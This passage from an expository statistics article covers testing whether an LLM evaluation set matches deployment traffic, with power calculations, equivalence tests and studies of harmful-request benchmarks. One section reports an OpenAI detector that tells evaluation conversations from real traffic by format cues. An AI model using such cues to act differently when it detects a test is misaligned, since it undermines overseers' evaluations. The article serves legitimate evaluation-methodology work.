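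Simulation solves this problem, as it did for the chi-square test, if the simulated scores use the same coarse scale. Perkins, Tygert and Ward use it for several other statistics on discrete data in *χ2 and classical exact tests often wildly misreport significance* (2011). Simulation corrects the p-value, but it can't restore the information lost by using a coarse score.

### How far a missing category moves the curve

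Let *m* be the share of traffic in the missing category, *H* the cumulative curve for that category alone, and *G* the curve for the rest of traffic. The traffic curve is a weighted average of the two, *F* = (1 − *m*)*G* + *mH*. If the source of the evaluation set lacks the category but otherwise matches traffic, its curve is *G*, and the gap is

*G* − *F* = *m*(*G* − *H*).

Since *G* and *H* both lie between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed *m*. It reaches *m* only if the variable completely separates the category from the other prompts, for example if every harmful prompt has a higher harm score than every harmless prompt.

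The three harmful categories in the example have a combined share of 0.001, so leaving them out can create a gap of at most 0.001 between the two curves. With 2,000 prompts, the critical value is 0.030, about 30 times that gap. The test would reject a source with no harmful prompts about 5% of the time, the same rate as for a true match. Lowering the critical value to 0.001 takes (1.36/0.001)², or about 1.8 million prompts. At that size the test would always reject such a source, because the set's curve would reach 1 where the traffic curve is at 0.999. About 1.6 million prompts would give 80% power.

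These figures assume a perfect harm score. If the largest difference between *G* and *H* were 0.2, which is possible for prompt length, the gap would be 0.0002 and the number of prompts required would rise to about 46 million. If harmful prompts had the same distribution of lengths as other prompts, no number of prompts would be enough.

The size of the reference sample matters too. When the analyst compares two samples of sizes *n* and *N*, the critical value becomes 1.36 × √(1/*n* + 1/*N*). With a reference sample of a million prompts, the critical value can't fall below 0.00136 however large the evaluation set is, so the test would detect the absence of all harmful prompts less than half the time.

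### The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound

The same arithmetic follows from a more general result, which limits how far the curve of a sample can stray from the curve of its source. For *n* independent draws and any distance Δ,

P(max |*F<sub>n</sub>* − *F*| > Δ) ≤ 2e<sup>−2*n*Δ²</sup>.

Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved a bound of this form in 1956, and Pascal Massart proved in 1990 that it holds with the constant earlier work had suggested. The bound's leading term cannot be improved (Reeve, 2024, *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*). The bound holds for every sample size and for data with ties, though ties make it conservative.

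The analyst can turn the bound into a confidence band. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) gives the band's half-width as √(ln(2/*δ*)/(2*n*)), where *δ* is the accepted chance of error. With 2,000 prompts and *δ* = 5%, the half-width is 0.030, so the developer can be 95% confident that the whole curve for the source of the set lies within 0.030 of the curve for the set. The band is useful for checking prompt length, but it is too wide to distinguish a source with no harmful prompts from one with the right share.

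The band is so wide because its width is the same everywhere, so it must allow for the middle of the curve, where chance variation is largest. Reeve also proves a local version whose width varies along the curve. Suppose an analyst applies it only at the 99.9th percentile of a perfect harm score, and only to look for too few high scores. By this bound, a set with nothing above that point is inconsistent with traffic once *n* exceeds ln(20)/ln(1/0.999), or about 3,000, which is exactly the requirement for the direct count. The constant-width band requires the other 1.8 million prompts because it covers differences everywhere on the scale at once.

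### The Anderson–Darling requirement

The Anderson–Darling test gives more weight to the top of the scale, so it does better than Kolmogorov–Smirnov. To calculate how much better, assume again that harmful prompts occupy exactly the top 0.1% of harm scores, and write *u* for the percentile *F*(*x*). A source without harmful prompts produces two kinds of gap:

- Below the cutoff, where *u* is less than 1 − *m*, the gap is *um*/(1 − *m*). This part contributes [*m*²/(1 − *m*)²] × [ln(1/*m*) − 1 + *m*] to the integral.
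- Above the cutoff, the source's curve has already reached 1, so the gap is 1 − *u*. This part contributes −ln(1 − *m*) − *m*, which is about *m*²/2.

Together they come to about *m*² × [ln(1/*m*) − ½], which is 0.0000064 for *m* = 0.001. The missing prompts therefore add 0.0000064 × *n* to the average of *A*². With 2,000 prompts they add only 0.013 to a statistic that averages 1 by chance. This addition reaches the critical value of 2.49 when *n* is about 390,000. By a rough calculation, the test would reject about three-quarters of the time at that size and would need slightly more than 400,000 prompts for 80% power.

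The table compares these requirements with those of the tests on counts. The biological weapons column assumes a separate score that puts all prompts about biological weapons in the top 0.005%.

| Test | All three harmful categories missing | Biological weapons missing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct count | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| Eight-category chi-square, 80% power | 12,000 | 220,000 |
| Anderson–Darling | 390,000 | 106 million |
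| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 1.8 million | 740 million |

As the category gets rarer, the number of prompts needed grows faster for Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Anderson–Darling than for the direct count and the chi-square test. If the category's share falls by a factor of ten, the direct count and the chi-square test need about ten times as many prompts, while Kolmogorov–Smirnov needs 100 times as many and Anderson–Darling nearly 100 times. Anderson–Darling's weighting makes the gap at the cutoff large relative to chance variation, but this helps little because the statistic averages over all traffic, and only a tiny part of traffic lies near the cutoff.

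A developer with a perfect harm score would have no reason to run either test, because they could use the score to identify the harmful prompts and count them.

### Turning text into numbers

A single number leaves out nearly everything about a prompt, so tests on whole texts usually begin with an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for example, turns each text into 384 numbers. The analyst then tests whether the embeddings of the evaluation set and the reference sample could have come from the same distribution.

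Maximum mean discrepancy is a common measure of the distance between such clouds. It relies on a kernel *k*(*x*, *y*), a formula for the similarity of two points. The Gaussian kernel is a popular choice. It gives 1 when the two points are identical and falls toward 0 as they move apart, and analysts often set the scale of this fall to the median distance between points. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives the squared distance as

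MMD² = average *k*(*X*, *X*′) + average *k*(*Y*, *Y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*X*, *Y*),

where *X* and *X*′ are independent prompts from one source and *Y* and *Y*′ from the other. If the sources are the same, prompts from different sources are as similar on average as prompts from the same source, and the result is zero. The analyst estimates the averages from the two samples and can get a p-value by shuffling prompts between them.

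With some kernels, including the Gaussian, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) calls such kernels characteristic. For prompts, this guarantee applies to the embeddings, not the text. If the embedding model gives a harmless chemistry question and a dangerous one nearly the same numbers, the test will hardly distinguish them.

The choice of kernel also determines which differences matter. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses maximum mean discrepancy to check whether a company's API serves the model it advertises. One possible kernel counts two texts as similar only if they are identical. The squared distance is then the sum of squared differences in the share of each distinct text, much like the equally weighted statistic for categories. This kernel would be nearly useless for user prompts, because few people type exactly the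 same thing. The kernel that worked well in the study compares texts position by position, which suits the small distortions that appear when a provider compresses or modifies a model.

A missing category affects MMD as little as it affects a cumulative curve. If a category with share *m* is absent, the MMD between the source and traffic is *m* times the MMD between that category and the other prompts. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² can't exceed 2*m*², which is 0.000002 for all three harmful categories together. Chance variation in the estimate is around 1/*n*, though the exact figure depends on the kernel. For samples of 2,000, that is about 0.0005, a few hundred times the effect of the missing prompts.

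### MAUVE

MAUVE is a score from 0 to 1 for the similarity of two collections of text, where 1 means identical distributions. Pillutla and colleagues introduced it in *MAUVE* (2021) to compare machine-written text with human text. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Compute an embedding for every text in both collections.
2. Group all the embeddings into clusters, and find the share of each collection in each cluster. Call the two lists of shares *P* and *Q*.
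3. Mix the lists in varying proportions, *R* = *λP* + (1 − *λ*)*Q*, and measure how far *P* and *Q* each are from the mixture. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ.
4. Convert each divergence *d* to e<sup>−*cd*</sup>, where *c* is a scaling constant, usually 5. Plot the two converted values against each other for every *λ* between 0 and 1. The score is the area under this curve.

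In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) applied MAUVE to real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their data. They kept the first message of each English conversation and compared samples of 1,000 prompts.

| Samples compared | Average MAUVE |
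|---|---|
| Random samples of all prompts | 0.96 |
| Different groups of users | 0.61 |
| Different periods | 0.54 |
| Different regions | 0.05 |

The user groups differed in how early people started using the service and how many prompts they sent. The regions included California, Paris and Tokyo. Seegmiller and Preum also tried three other measures and found that MAUVE best separated real shifts from random samples. Prompts from one part of a service's user base can therefore poorly represent prompts from another.

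Random samples scored 0.96 rather than 1 because of chance and the details of the calculation, so a score of 0.96 would be no evidence of a mismatch in samples of this size. It would also be no evidence that rare categories are present. In the best case for detection, the clustering would put all harmful prompts in their own cluster. Even then, if they made up 0.1% of one distribution and none of the other, the score without sampling error would fall only from 1 to about 0.99999.

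### Two harmful-request benchmarks against ordinary use

Kaur used several of these methods to compare two public benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 requests) and a version of HarmBench (400 requests), with real use. The real prompts were 9,089 opening messages, drawn at random and without duplicates from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations.

Kaur represented each prompt with TF-IDF, which weights words by how distinctive they are, and with an all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embedding. The average similarity between two benchmark prompts was 0.18 with TF-IDF and 0.19 with embeddings, compared with 0.057 and 0.055 between a benchmark prompt and a real one. By both measures, benchmark prompts were on average more than three times as similar to each other as to real prompts.

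This ratio doesn't prove much on its own, because any set of prompts on a narrow subject will be more similar to itself than to a broad mixture, even if the mixture contains plenty of prompts just like it. Maximum mean discrepancy accounts for this by including the similarity of real prompts to each other, and it also showed a separation. So did the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both sets of points onto many random lines and measures how far one set would have to move along them to match the other.

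The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real prompts (0.014 to 0.020). Kaur concludes that the benchmarks do not jointly determine what deployment looks like. Kaur also says they sample a narrow and partly redundant region of harmful requests, which is harder to reconcile with the distance between them.

The most important caveat, which Kaur raises, is that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, while deployment traffic also includes deliberate attacks and attempts at misuse. A benchmark of harmful requests could be far from ordinary use but close to these attacks and misuse attempts. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question. The study shows that AdvBench and HarmBench don't resemble ordinary traffic, and their designers never intended them to. It does not show whether they resemble the harmful requests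 that real users send.

### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

Another approach is to train a classifier to guess which of the two sources a prompt came from. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The analyst takes equal numbers of prompts from each source, labels them by source, shuffles them, and trains the classifier on part of the data. The test statistic is the classifier's accuracy on the rest. If the two sources have the same distribution, no classifier can do better than chance, so the number of correct answers behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. An accuracy well above 50% is evidence of a mismatch.

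This method works very well for large differences. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used it to compare papers on Bayesian methods with papers on deep learning from the same machine learning conference. With 216 held-out examples, the test using a small neural network rejected the hypothesis of equal distributions every time. The method also helps explain a rejection, because the analyst can read the prompts that the classifier classified most confidently.

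With a poor classifier, the test is still valid but less likely to detect a mismatch, as *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) shows for a related test. Prompts used to train the classifier can't be used to measure its accuracy, so training on more of them leaves fewer for the test. Using accuracy as the test statistic also loses some power, even in favorable conditions. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) found that for a simple type of classifier and bell-shaped data, the test's power followed the best achievable power closely but always stayed below it.

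### OpenAI's evaluation detector

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI ran a similar comparison on complete conversations, asking GPT-5.2 to classify each one as real traffic or an evaluation. This detector relied on what GPT-5.2 had already learned about how tests look, because they did not train it on the two sets. They applied it to real conversations with GPT-5.2, traditional evaluations, and replayed traffic, in which GPT-5.2 wrote a new final response to a real conversation.

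| Conversations | Number | Labeled as an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional evaluations, six groups | 360 to 10,000 per group | 98.9–100% |
| Real traffic | 300,000 | 5.38% |
| Replayed traffic | 224,000 | 5.12% |

The six groups of traditional evaluations included tests of scheming, coding, mathematics and question answering. The detector's written reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabeled as evaluations came from people informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

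Replayed traffic was far closer to real traffic than any traditional evaluation was, but the two rates still differ by more than chance would explain. Across both samples, the detector labeled 5.27% of conversations as evaluations. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is therefore

√(0.0527 × 0.9473 × (1/300,000 + 1/224,000)) ≈ 0.00062.

The difference of 0.0026 is about 4.2 standard errors. If the conversations were independent, a difference this large in either direction would occur by chance only about three times in 100,000. They may not be independent, because one person can contribute several similar conversations. Such clustering would have to multiply the variance of the difference by about 4.5 to make it non-significant at the 5% level.

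The difference is more likely to come from the new responses, or the conditions under which OpenAI generated them, than from the users' messages, since OpenAI took these from real traffic in both cases. The difference is also so small that someone who used the detector's label to guess whether a conversation was real or replayed would be right only about 50.13% of the time.

Williams and colleagues also tested whether a detector built on GPT-5.4 could tell real from simulated continuations of coding sessions, using about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees. The model calls outside tools in these sessions, so a replay has to simulate the tools' answers. The detector saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulator more information, including the original session,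 the code as it stood at the time, and a database of past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A stronger detector might still be able to tell the two apart.

### Why a classifier near 50% can miss a rare category

A classifier's best possible accuracy is 50% plus half the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any one event's probabilities under the two distributions. If a source lacks a category with share *m* but otherwise matches traffic, the distance is exactly *m*, because the probabilities differ most for the event that a prompt belongs to the missing category.

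If all three harmful categories were missing from the evaluation set, even the best possible classifier would therefore be right only 50.05% of the time. It would correctly attribute every harmful prompt to traffic but do no better than chance on the rest. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula, an analyst would need about 6.2 million held-out prompts for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. With 2,000 held-out prompts, the chance is 5.5%, barely above the false alarm rate. If only the biological weapons prompts were missing, the best accuracy would be 50.0025%, and the analyst would need about 2.5 billion held-out prompts.

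A real classifier would do worse, because it would first have to learn that harmful prompts distinguish the two sources. Suppose the analyst has 2,000 prompts from each source and uses half for training. The training data would contain about one harmful prompt on average. The classifier could not tell that this prompt reflects a real difference between the sources, since thousands of harmless prompts also appear in only one of the two samples.

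OpenAI's detector could also miss the absence of a rare category. Removing a category that makes up 0.1% of conversations could change the fraction the detector labels as evaluations by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is less than half the existing difference between real and replayed traffic. Two sets could have the same detection rate even if one contained no harmful requests.

A subject missing from the evaluation set may stand out among the prompts that a classifier most confidently assigns to traffic, even when its overall accuracy is close to 50%, so reading those prompts can help. But no classifier can make up for a small evaluation set. With 2,000 prompts, no valid 5% test, even one on the full text, can exceed the 37% ceiling on the chance of detecting a complete absence of harmful prompts.

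## Why failing to reject does not show a match

A p-value above 5% supports the claim that an evaluation set matches deployment traffic only if the test would probably have rejected a set that differed in a way that matters. With 200 prompts, a set with far too many writing requests will often pass, and a developer can turn a failing set into a passing one by discarding prompts at random. With a million prompts, the test rejects sets that differ only trivially from traffic. With 2,000 prompts, the test can have high power to detect differences in common categories but not in rare harmful ones, so a pass may be good evidence only about the common categories.

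### The argument from a passed test

The reasoning from a pass to a match has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the source of the evaluation set differed from traffic in a way that matters, the test would probably reject.
2. The test did not reject.
3. Therefore the source does not differ from traffic in a way that matters.

The p-value is enough to establish the second premise. The first is a claim about the test's power, which the developer has to calculate separately for each difference of concern.

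Suppose Common 1, which makes up 30% of traffic in the eight-category example, consists of writing requests. If writing made up 35% of the source and the other categories shrank in proportion, the chi-square test with its exact critical value would reject a set of 2,000 prompts roughly 95% of the time. If the source instead had no harmful prompts, the same test would reject only 0.8% of the time. A pass is therefore strong evidence against the surplus of writing requests, but it is no evidence that the source contains harmful prompts, because a source without them is slightly more likely to pass than one that matches traffic.

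### The same surplus at different sample sizes

The effect of sample size is easiest to see with writing requests alone. The usual statistic is the difference between the observed share and 30%, divided by its standard error:

*z* = (observed share − 0.30) / √(0.30 × 0.70 / *n*).

The test rejects at the 5% level if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval for the share of writing requests in the source of each set.

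| Prompts | Writing share in set | *z* | Result | Plausible share in source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 35% | 1.5 | Pass | 28–42% |
| 2,000 | 35% | 4.9 | Reject | 33–37% |
| 1,000,000 | 30.5% | 10.9 | Reject | 30.4–30.6% |

The first two sets have the same surplus, but only the larger one fails. The set of 200 passes even though writing could easily make up 40% of its source. The set of a million fails with the largest *z* of the three, yet it offers the best evidence of closeness, because it shows that the share of writing in its source is within about 0.6 percentage points of the share in traffic.

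### Absence of evidence in medical trials

Medical researchers have often made the same mistake. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, object to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between treatments, because the word implies that the trial has shown there is no difference. They cite a review of 71 trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with p-values above 0.1. Only 30% of those trials had enough patients to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness.

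One of the trials they discuss compared a drug with an injection treatment for bleeding veins. The investigators reported that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

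Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, only five of which had significant results. Pooled, the trials showed a highly significant 22% reduction in deaths. The many inconclusive trials had long delayed recognition of the treatment's value. A developer who tests a new set of 200 prompts every month could miss a mismatch in the same way. Ten sets with 70 writing requests each would all pass, but pooling them gives 700 writing requests in 2,000 prompts and a *z* of 4.9.

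### Discarding prompts at random

If small sets pass more easily, a developer can make a failing set pass by shrinking it. When a developer keeps a random 200 prompts from the set of 2,000 with 700 writing requests, the writing share will still be 35% on average, but about 65% of such subsets will pass. Even if the developer cut the set for an innocent reason, such as the cost of grading responses, the smaller set can pass without resembling traffic any better than the original did.

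Imai, King and Stuart (2008) demonstrated this effect with real data in *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference*. They discuss studies in which researchers can't assign treatments at random and instead discard or reuse subjects until the treated and untreated groups look alike. Many researchers stop when a significance test no longer finds a difference between the groups. Imai and colleagues call this the balance test fallacy and cite examples from economics, medicine, psychology and statistics.

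Their data covered 428 students at a school with a program to reduce dropout and 434 at a comparison school. The groups' average scores on an earlier mathematics test differed, with a *t*-statistic of 3.7. Imai and colleagues discarded students from the comparison school at random and averaged the results over 5,000 repetitions. As they discarded more students, the *t*-statistic fell to 1.6, below the usual threshold of about 2, while the average difference in scores stayed the same. The p-value of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rose steadily.

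They also argue that balance is a property of the particular groups being studied, so researchers can measure it directly and don't need a test. This applies in part to evaluation sets. If writing requests make up 35% of a fixed set and 30% of traffic, the set has too many, whatever the p-value. The developer needs statistical inference only for what they haven't fully observed, such as the traffic a reference sample was drawn from or the source of future prompts.

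The bias from an imbalance depends on both its size and how strongly the unbalanced characteristic affects the outcome, so no threshold guarantees that an imbalance is harmless. Suppose a model fails on 20% of harmful prompts and 0.01% of all others. If harmful prompts make up 0.1% of traffic, the overall failure rate is 0.03%. An evaluation set with no harmful prompts would give 0.01%, a third of the true rate. A surplus of five percentage points in writing requests would not change the result if the model failed on them as rarely as on other harmless prompts. Imai and colleagues therefore recommend reducing imbalance as far as possible and tracking it with measures that don't depend on sample size, such as the difference in means.

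### The large-sample objection

Statisticians have known about the opposite problem, rejection of trivial differences, since the early days of the chi-square test. *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World* (Lindsay and Liu, 2009) quotes a 1938 argument by the statistician Joseph Berkson that no real measurements follow a normal curve exactly, so a chi-square test on something like 200,000 observations will always reject it. Berkson said of this large-sample test that "it is no test at all", because its result is known in advance. He saw no use in testing a smaller sample either, since statisticians agree that a large sample is better than a small one.

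Lindsay and Liu illustrate the point with the blood pressures of 1,239 women. A plot shows that the data follow a normal curve closely except at the extremes, and they expect many statisticians would be happy to use a normal model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test nevertheless rejects normality, with a p-value of 0.0016. When they drew random samples of 100 from the same data, the test rejected normality in only 13% of them.

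Berkson's objection relies on the fact that no measured quantity follows a normal curve exactly. But an evaluation set that a developer draws at random from last month's traffic does have the same distribution as that traffic, so a valid test at the 5% level would reject it about 5% of the time, whatever its size. The objection applies once the developer wants to draw conclusions about future traffic. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that the vocabulary, topics, syntax and meaning of text shift systematically over time in three large collections used to train language models. If user prompts shift too, the set will not exactly match next month's traffic, and a test with a large enough sample will detect the difference.

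Lindsay and Liu suggest asking how large a sample has to be before the test rejects half the time, a number they call the model credibility index. For the blood pressure data and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, it is 315. The index describes the size of the mismatch rather than the size of the available sample, and it grows with the inverse square of the distance between the two distributions. It is about 320 prompts for a source with 35% writing requests instead of 30%, and about 32,000 for one with 30.5%.

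The developer still can't tell from an index of 32,000 whether the difference matters. If the model fails on 1% of writing requests and 0.5% of other prompts, raising the writing share from 30% to 30.5% changes the overall failure rate from 0.65% to 0.6525%, which would affect few decisions.

In 1954, Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann replied to Berkson by proposing a wider null hypothesis that includes every distribution close enough for practical purposes. The encyclopedia article *Goodness of Fit* gives the example of allowing a gap of up to 0.07 between two cumulative curves. A test of this wider hypothesis no longer rejects it because of trivial differences in large samples. But closeness is still the null hypothesis, so a sample can still pass because it is too small. To get evidence of closeness, the analyst has to reverse the hypotheses.

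### When a pass counts as evidence

Passing a goodness-of-fit test can still be informative if the test had high power. Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of power with Egon Pearson, discussed this in a 1955 reply to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Mayo (2026), in *Power and Severity with nonsignificant results*, quotes Neyman's view that it is "a little rash" to trust a hypothesis merely because a test failed to reject it. In Carnap's example, the test had very little chance of detecting a departure from the hypothesis. Neyman added that the situation would have been "radically different" if the power had been above 0.95.

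Mayo and Spanos (2006) refine this idea in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*. A claim passes a severe test if the test would very probably have given a less favorable result had the claim been false. Power measures something slightly different, because it is the same for every pass, including one that barely escaped rejection. Mayo and Spanos calculate the chance of a worse fit than the one observed if the claim were false, which they call attained power.

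Suppose a set of 2,000 prompts contains 610 writing requests, ten more than expected. The test doesn't reject, since *z* is only 0.5. Both kinds of power depend on the surplus that the developer wants to rule out:

| Writing share in source | Chance that the test rejects | Chance of more than 610 writing requests |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 16% | 68% |
| 32% | 49% | 92% |
| 33% | 82% | 99% |
| 35% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

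If writing made up 33% of the source, 99% of sets would contain more than 610 writing requests. The result is therefore strong evidence that the share is below 33%, even though the power against 33% was only 82%. It is poor evidence that the share is below 31%, and claiming that it is below 31% would be what Mayo and Spanos call a fallacy of acceptance. In their example, "Ms Rosy" takes a non-significant result as proof that a discrepancy is at most 0.1, although a discrepancy of exactly 0.1 would produce a result at least that insignificant 84% of the time.

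The developer has to choose the size of difference in these calculations based on what matters to them, not on the data. Some analysts instead calculate "observed power", the power to detect a difference as large as the one in the sample. In a test like this one, observed power is below about 50% whenever the result is not significant, so it adds no information beyond the p-value.

Berkson later defended some inferences from a pass. *Tests of significance considered as evidence* (1942) argues that a result that is common under the null hypothesis is prima facie evidence for it, but that this evidence is reliable only in very large samples. The inference also depends on whether some alternative would make the result relatively frequent. There is such an alternative for biological weapons prompts in a set of 2,000, because a source with none of them passes any valid 5% test at least 94.5% of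 the time, about as often as a true match does.

### What a rejection and a pass each license

Perkins and colleagues accept that models outside the physical sciences are rarely exactly right, but defend goodness-of-fit tests as most useful for checking whether a discrepancy is larger than random fluctuation would produce. An analyst needs to know this before trying to explain the discrepancy. In the set of 200 prompts, the ten extra writing requests could easily be due to chance, so a developer would be unwise to start looking for another cause. But the test can't show that they are due to chance, because a source with 35% writing requests would typically produce the same surplus.

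A rejection by a valid test is evidence that something in the null hypothesis is false. The source's shares may differ from those of traffic, or the prompts may not be independent, for example because several came from the same user. Mayo and Spanos warn that rejecting the assumption of independent random draws does not show which departure from it occurred. The p-value also does not give the size of a difference. At the same p-value, a rejection from a larger sample indicates a smaller discrepancy.

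Differences in processing can also cause a rejection. Lindsay and Liu tested the heights of 2,603 women, recorded to a tenth of a centimeter, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject a normal curve. When they rounded the heights to whole centimeters, the p-value fell to 0.000, because rounding turns a smooth curve into steps. A developer who scores the evaluation set in whole numbers and traffic in decimals could get a rejection for the same reason.

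A rejection is most informative when the developer used random sampling to draw the set from traffic. Imai and colleagues quote the statistician Stephen Senn, who made the similar point that in randomized trials, any significance test for balance can only check whether the randomization worked. For an evaluation set, a rejection might reveal that the sampling software dropped long conversations.

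If the evaluation set passes, the developer can say that they found no difference larger than chance would explain on this test. They can also rule out each specific difference that would very probably have produced a worse fit than the one observed, such as a writing share of 33% in the example above. Neither finding shows that the set matches deployment traffic in general.

### Testing until the set passes

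All these calculations assume that the developer ran one planned test on one set. Suppose a test has 90% power against some mismatch, and a developer whose source has that mismatch draws up to ten sets, stopping at the first that passes. All ten fail with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%, so the source passes 65% of the time. The whole procedure has 35% power, although the developer may still report 90% for the final set. With no limit on draws, every source that can pass will eventually do so, and the pass carries no information about the source.

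Redrawing brings the set closer to traffic on whatever the test measures. Imai and colleagues describe the equivalent practice in experiments, repeating the randomization until the groups look balanced, as an inefficient form of blocking. Blocking fixes the balance in advance. A developer who wants 30% writing requests in a set of 2,000 can take 600 of them, but testing those shares would be pointless. A set with exactly the expected number of prompts in each common category, two about self-harm and none in the other harmful categories would have a chi-square statistic of 0.5 and a p-value of about 0.999. Random draws would fit that well less than once in a thousand times. *Goodness of Fit* notes that a p-value above 0.95 can be a warning that someone slanted the data or that the sampling was not random.

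Choosing among tests after seeing the data causes a similar problem. If five independent tests each have 80% power against a mismatch, the evaluation set will pass at least one of them 67% of the time, and a developer who reports only that one will usually miss the mismatch. A critic who wants the set to fail can do the reverse, since at least one of five independent 5% tests will reject a true match 23% of the time. Real tests on the same prompts are not independent, so the actual figures will differ. *Goodness of Fit* compares choosing a test this way to receiving license plate 437918 and being impressed that the first two digits add up to the third and the last two to the fourth.

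A developer can still use several tests by deciding beforehand that the set fails if any of them rejects. With five tests, running each at the 1% level keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%. The relevant power is then that of the whole procedure. If a rejection leads the developer to a real fault in the sampling, they can fix it and test a fresh set, provided the report includes the first result and the reason for the second draw.

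## Tests that can show closeness, and what they cost

An equivalence test can show that the source of an evaluation set is close to deployment traffic. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest difference that still counts as a match, and declares a match only if the data rule out every larger difference. The choice of margin matters more than the choice of test. A source with no harmful prompts at all would meet a total variation margin of 0.01. Setting a separate margin for each category avoids this problem but requires many prompts. For example, it takes about 360,000 prompts to show that the share of biological weapons prompts is within a factor of two of their share of deployment traffic.

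### Reversing the burden of proof

Wellek (2021), in *Testing for goodness rather than lack of fit of continuous probability distributions*, objects to the name "goodness-of-fit test", because a significant result shows a lack of fit. Textbooks often suggest that people who want to establish a fit raise the significance threshold from 5% to 10% and accept the fit if the test still does not reject. Wellek points out that this puts no limit on the chance of accepting a bad fit.

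An equivalence test does limit that chance, because it swaps the hypotheses. If *D* is a measure of the distance between the source of the evaluation set and traffic, and *θ* is the margin, then

- the null hypothesis is *D* ≥ *θ* (the two differ by at least the margin), and
- the alternative is *D* < *θ* (they are close enough).

At the 5% level, a source that differs by the margin or more has at most a 5% chance of being certified. A small sample now makes certification harder for the developer, because it cannot rule out large differences. According to *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, these tests were first used in drug research to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an established one.

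### Two one-sided tests for one share

The simplest equivalence test covers a single share. Suppose writing requests make up 30% of traffic, and the developer will accept any source in which they make up between 27% and 33%. The developer runs two tests, each at the 5% level:

1. Test the hypothesis that the share in the source is 27% or less.
2. Test the hypothesis that it is 33% or more.

If both tests reject, the developer concludes that the share lies between the two limits. When a source's share is actually outside the margin, one of the two hypotheses is true, and the developer would have to reject it to certify the source. That happens at most 5% of the time, so running two tests does not double the risk of error. The procedure is equivalent to checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the share fits entirely between 27% and 33%.

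For a set of 2,000 prompts with 610 writing requests, the first test gives a p-value of 0.0002 and the second gives 0.009, so the set passes. The table compares the two kinds of test on this set and four others.

| Prompts | Writing share in set | Goodness-of-fit test | Within 3 points of traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30.5% | Pass | Not shown |
| 200 | 35% | Pass | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 30.5% | Pass | Shown |
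| 2,000 | 35% | Reject | Not shown |
| 1,000,000 | 30.5% | Reject | Shown |

The set of a million prompts fails the goodness-of-fit test but passes the equivalence test. No set of 200 prompts can pass the equivalence test because the confidence interval is wider than the permitted range, so a developer gains nothing by discarding prompts.

If the source matches traffic exactly, a set of 2,000 prompts has about an 80% chance of passing with this margin. Cutting the margin to one percentage point requires about 18,000 prompts, since the number grows with the inverse square of the margin. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* notes that the two one-sided tests procedure often has low power, so statisticians have looked for tests that handle the equivalence hypothesis directly.

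### Tests for a whole set of categories

To test all the categories together, the analyst needs one number for the distance between two lists of shares. Wellek's test uses the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. If *d* is the observed distance from the traffic shares, the test certifies a match when

*d*² < *θ*² − 1.645 × *v*/√*n*,

where *v*/√*n* is the estimated standard error of *d*². The observed distance has to be below the margin by enough to allow for chance.

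Wellek and Ziegler's documentation for *gofsimpt*, an R function that runs this test, includes an example with 100 observations in six categories. The counts are 17, 16, 25, 9, 16 and 17, the hypothesis is equal shares, and the margin is 0.15. The squared distance is 0.0129, and it would have to be below 0.0074 to show a match, so the test does not show one. Pearson's chi-square test on the same counts gives a p-value of 0.17, so it does not reject a match either, and 100 observations are too few to settle the question.

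Wellek's test relies on a large-sample approximation. Frey (2009), in *An exact multinomial test for equivalence*, objected that existing tests did not properly control the error rate in small and moderate samples, and developed an exact test. Frey measured distance by the largest gap between cumulative shares, so the result depends on the order of the categories, as it does for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Frey (2012), in *Testing for positive evidence of equally likely outcomes*, developed another exact test for the special case in which all outcomes should be about equally common, and applied it to the digits of pi, winning roulette numbers and lottery draws. Traffic categories are not equally common, so this second test has little use here.

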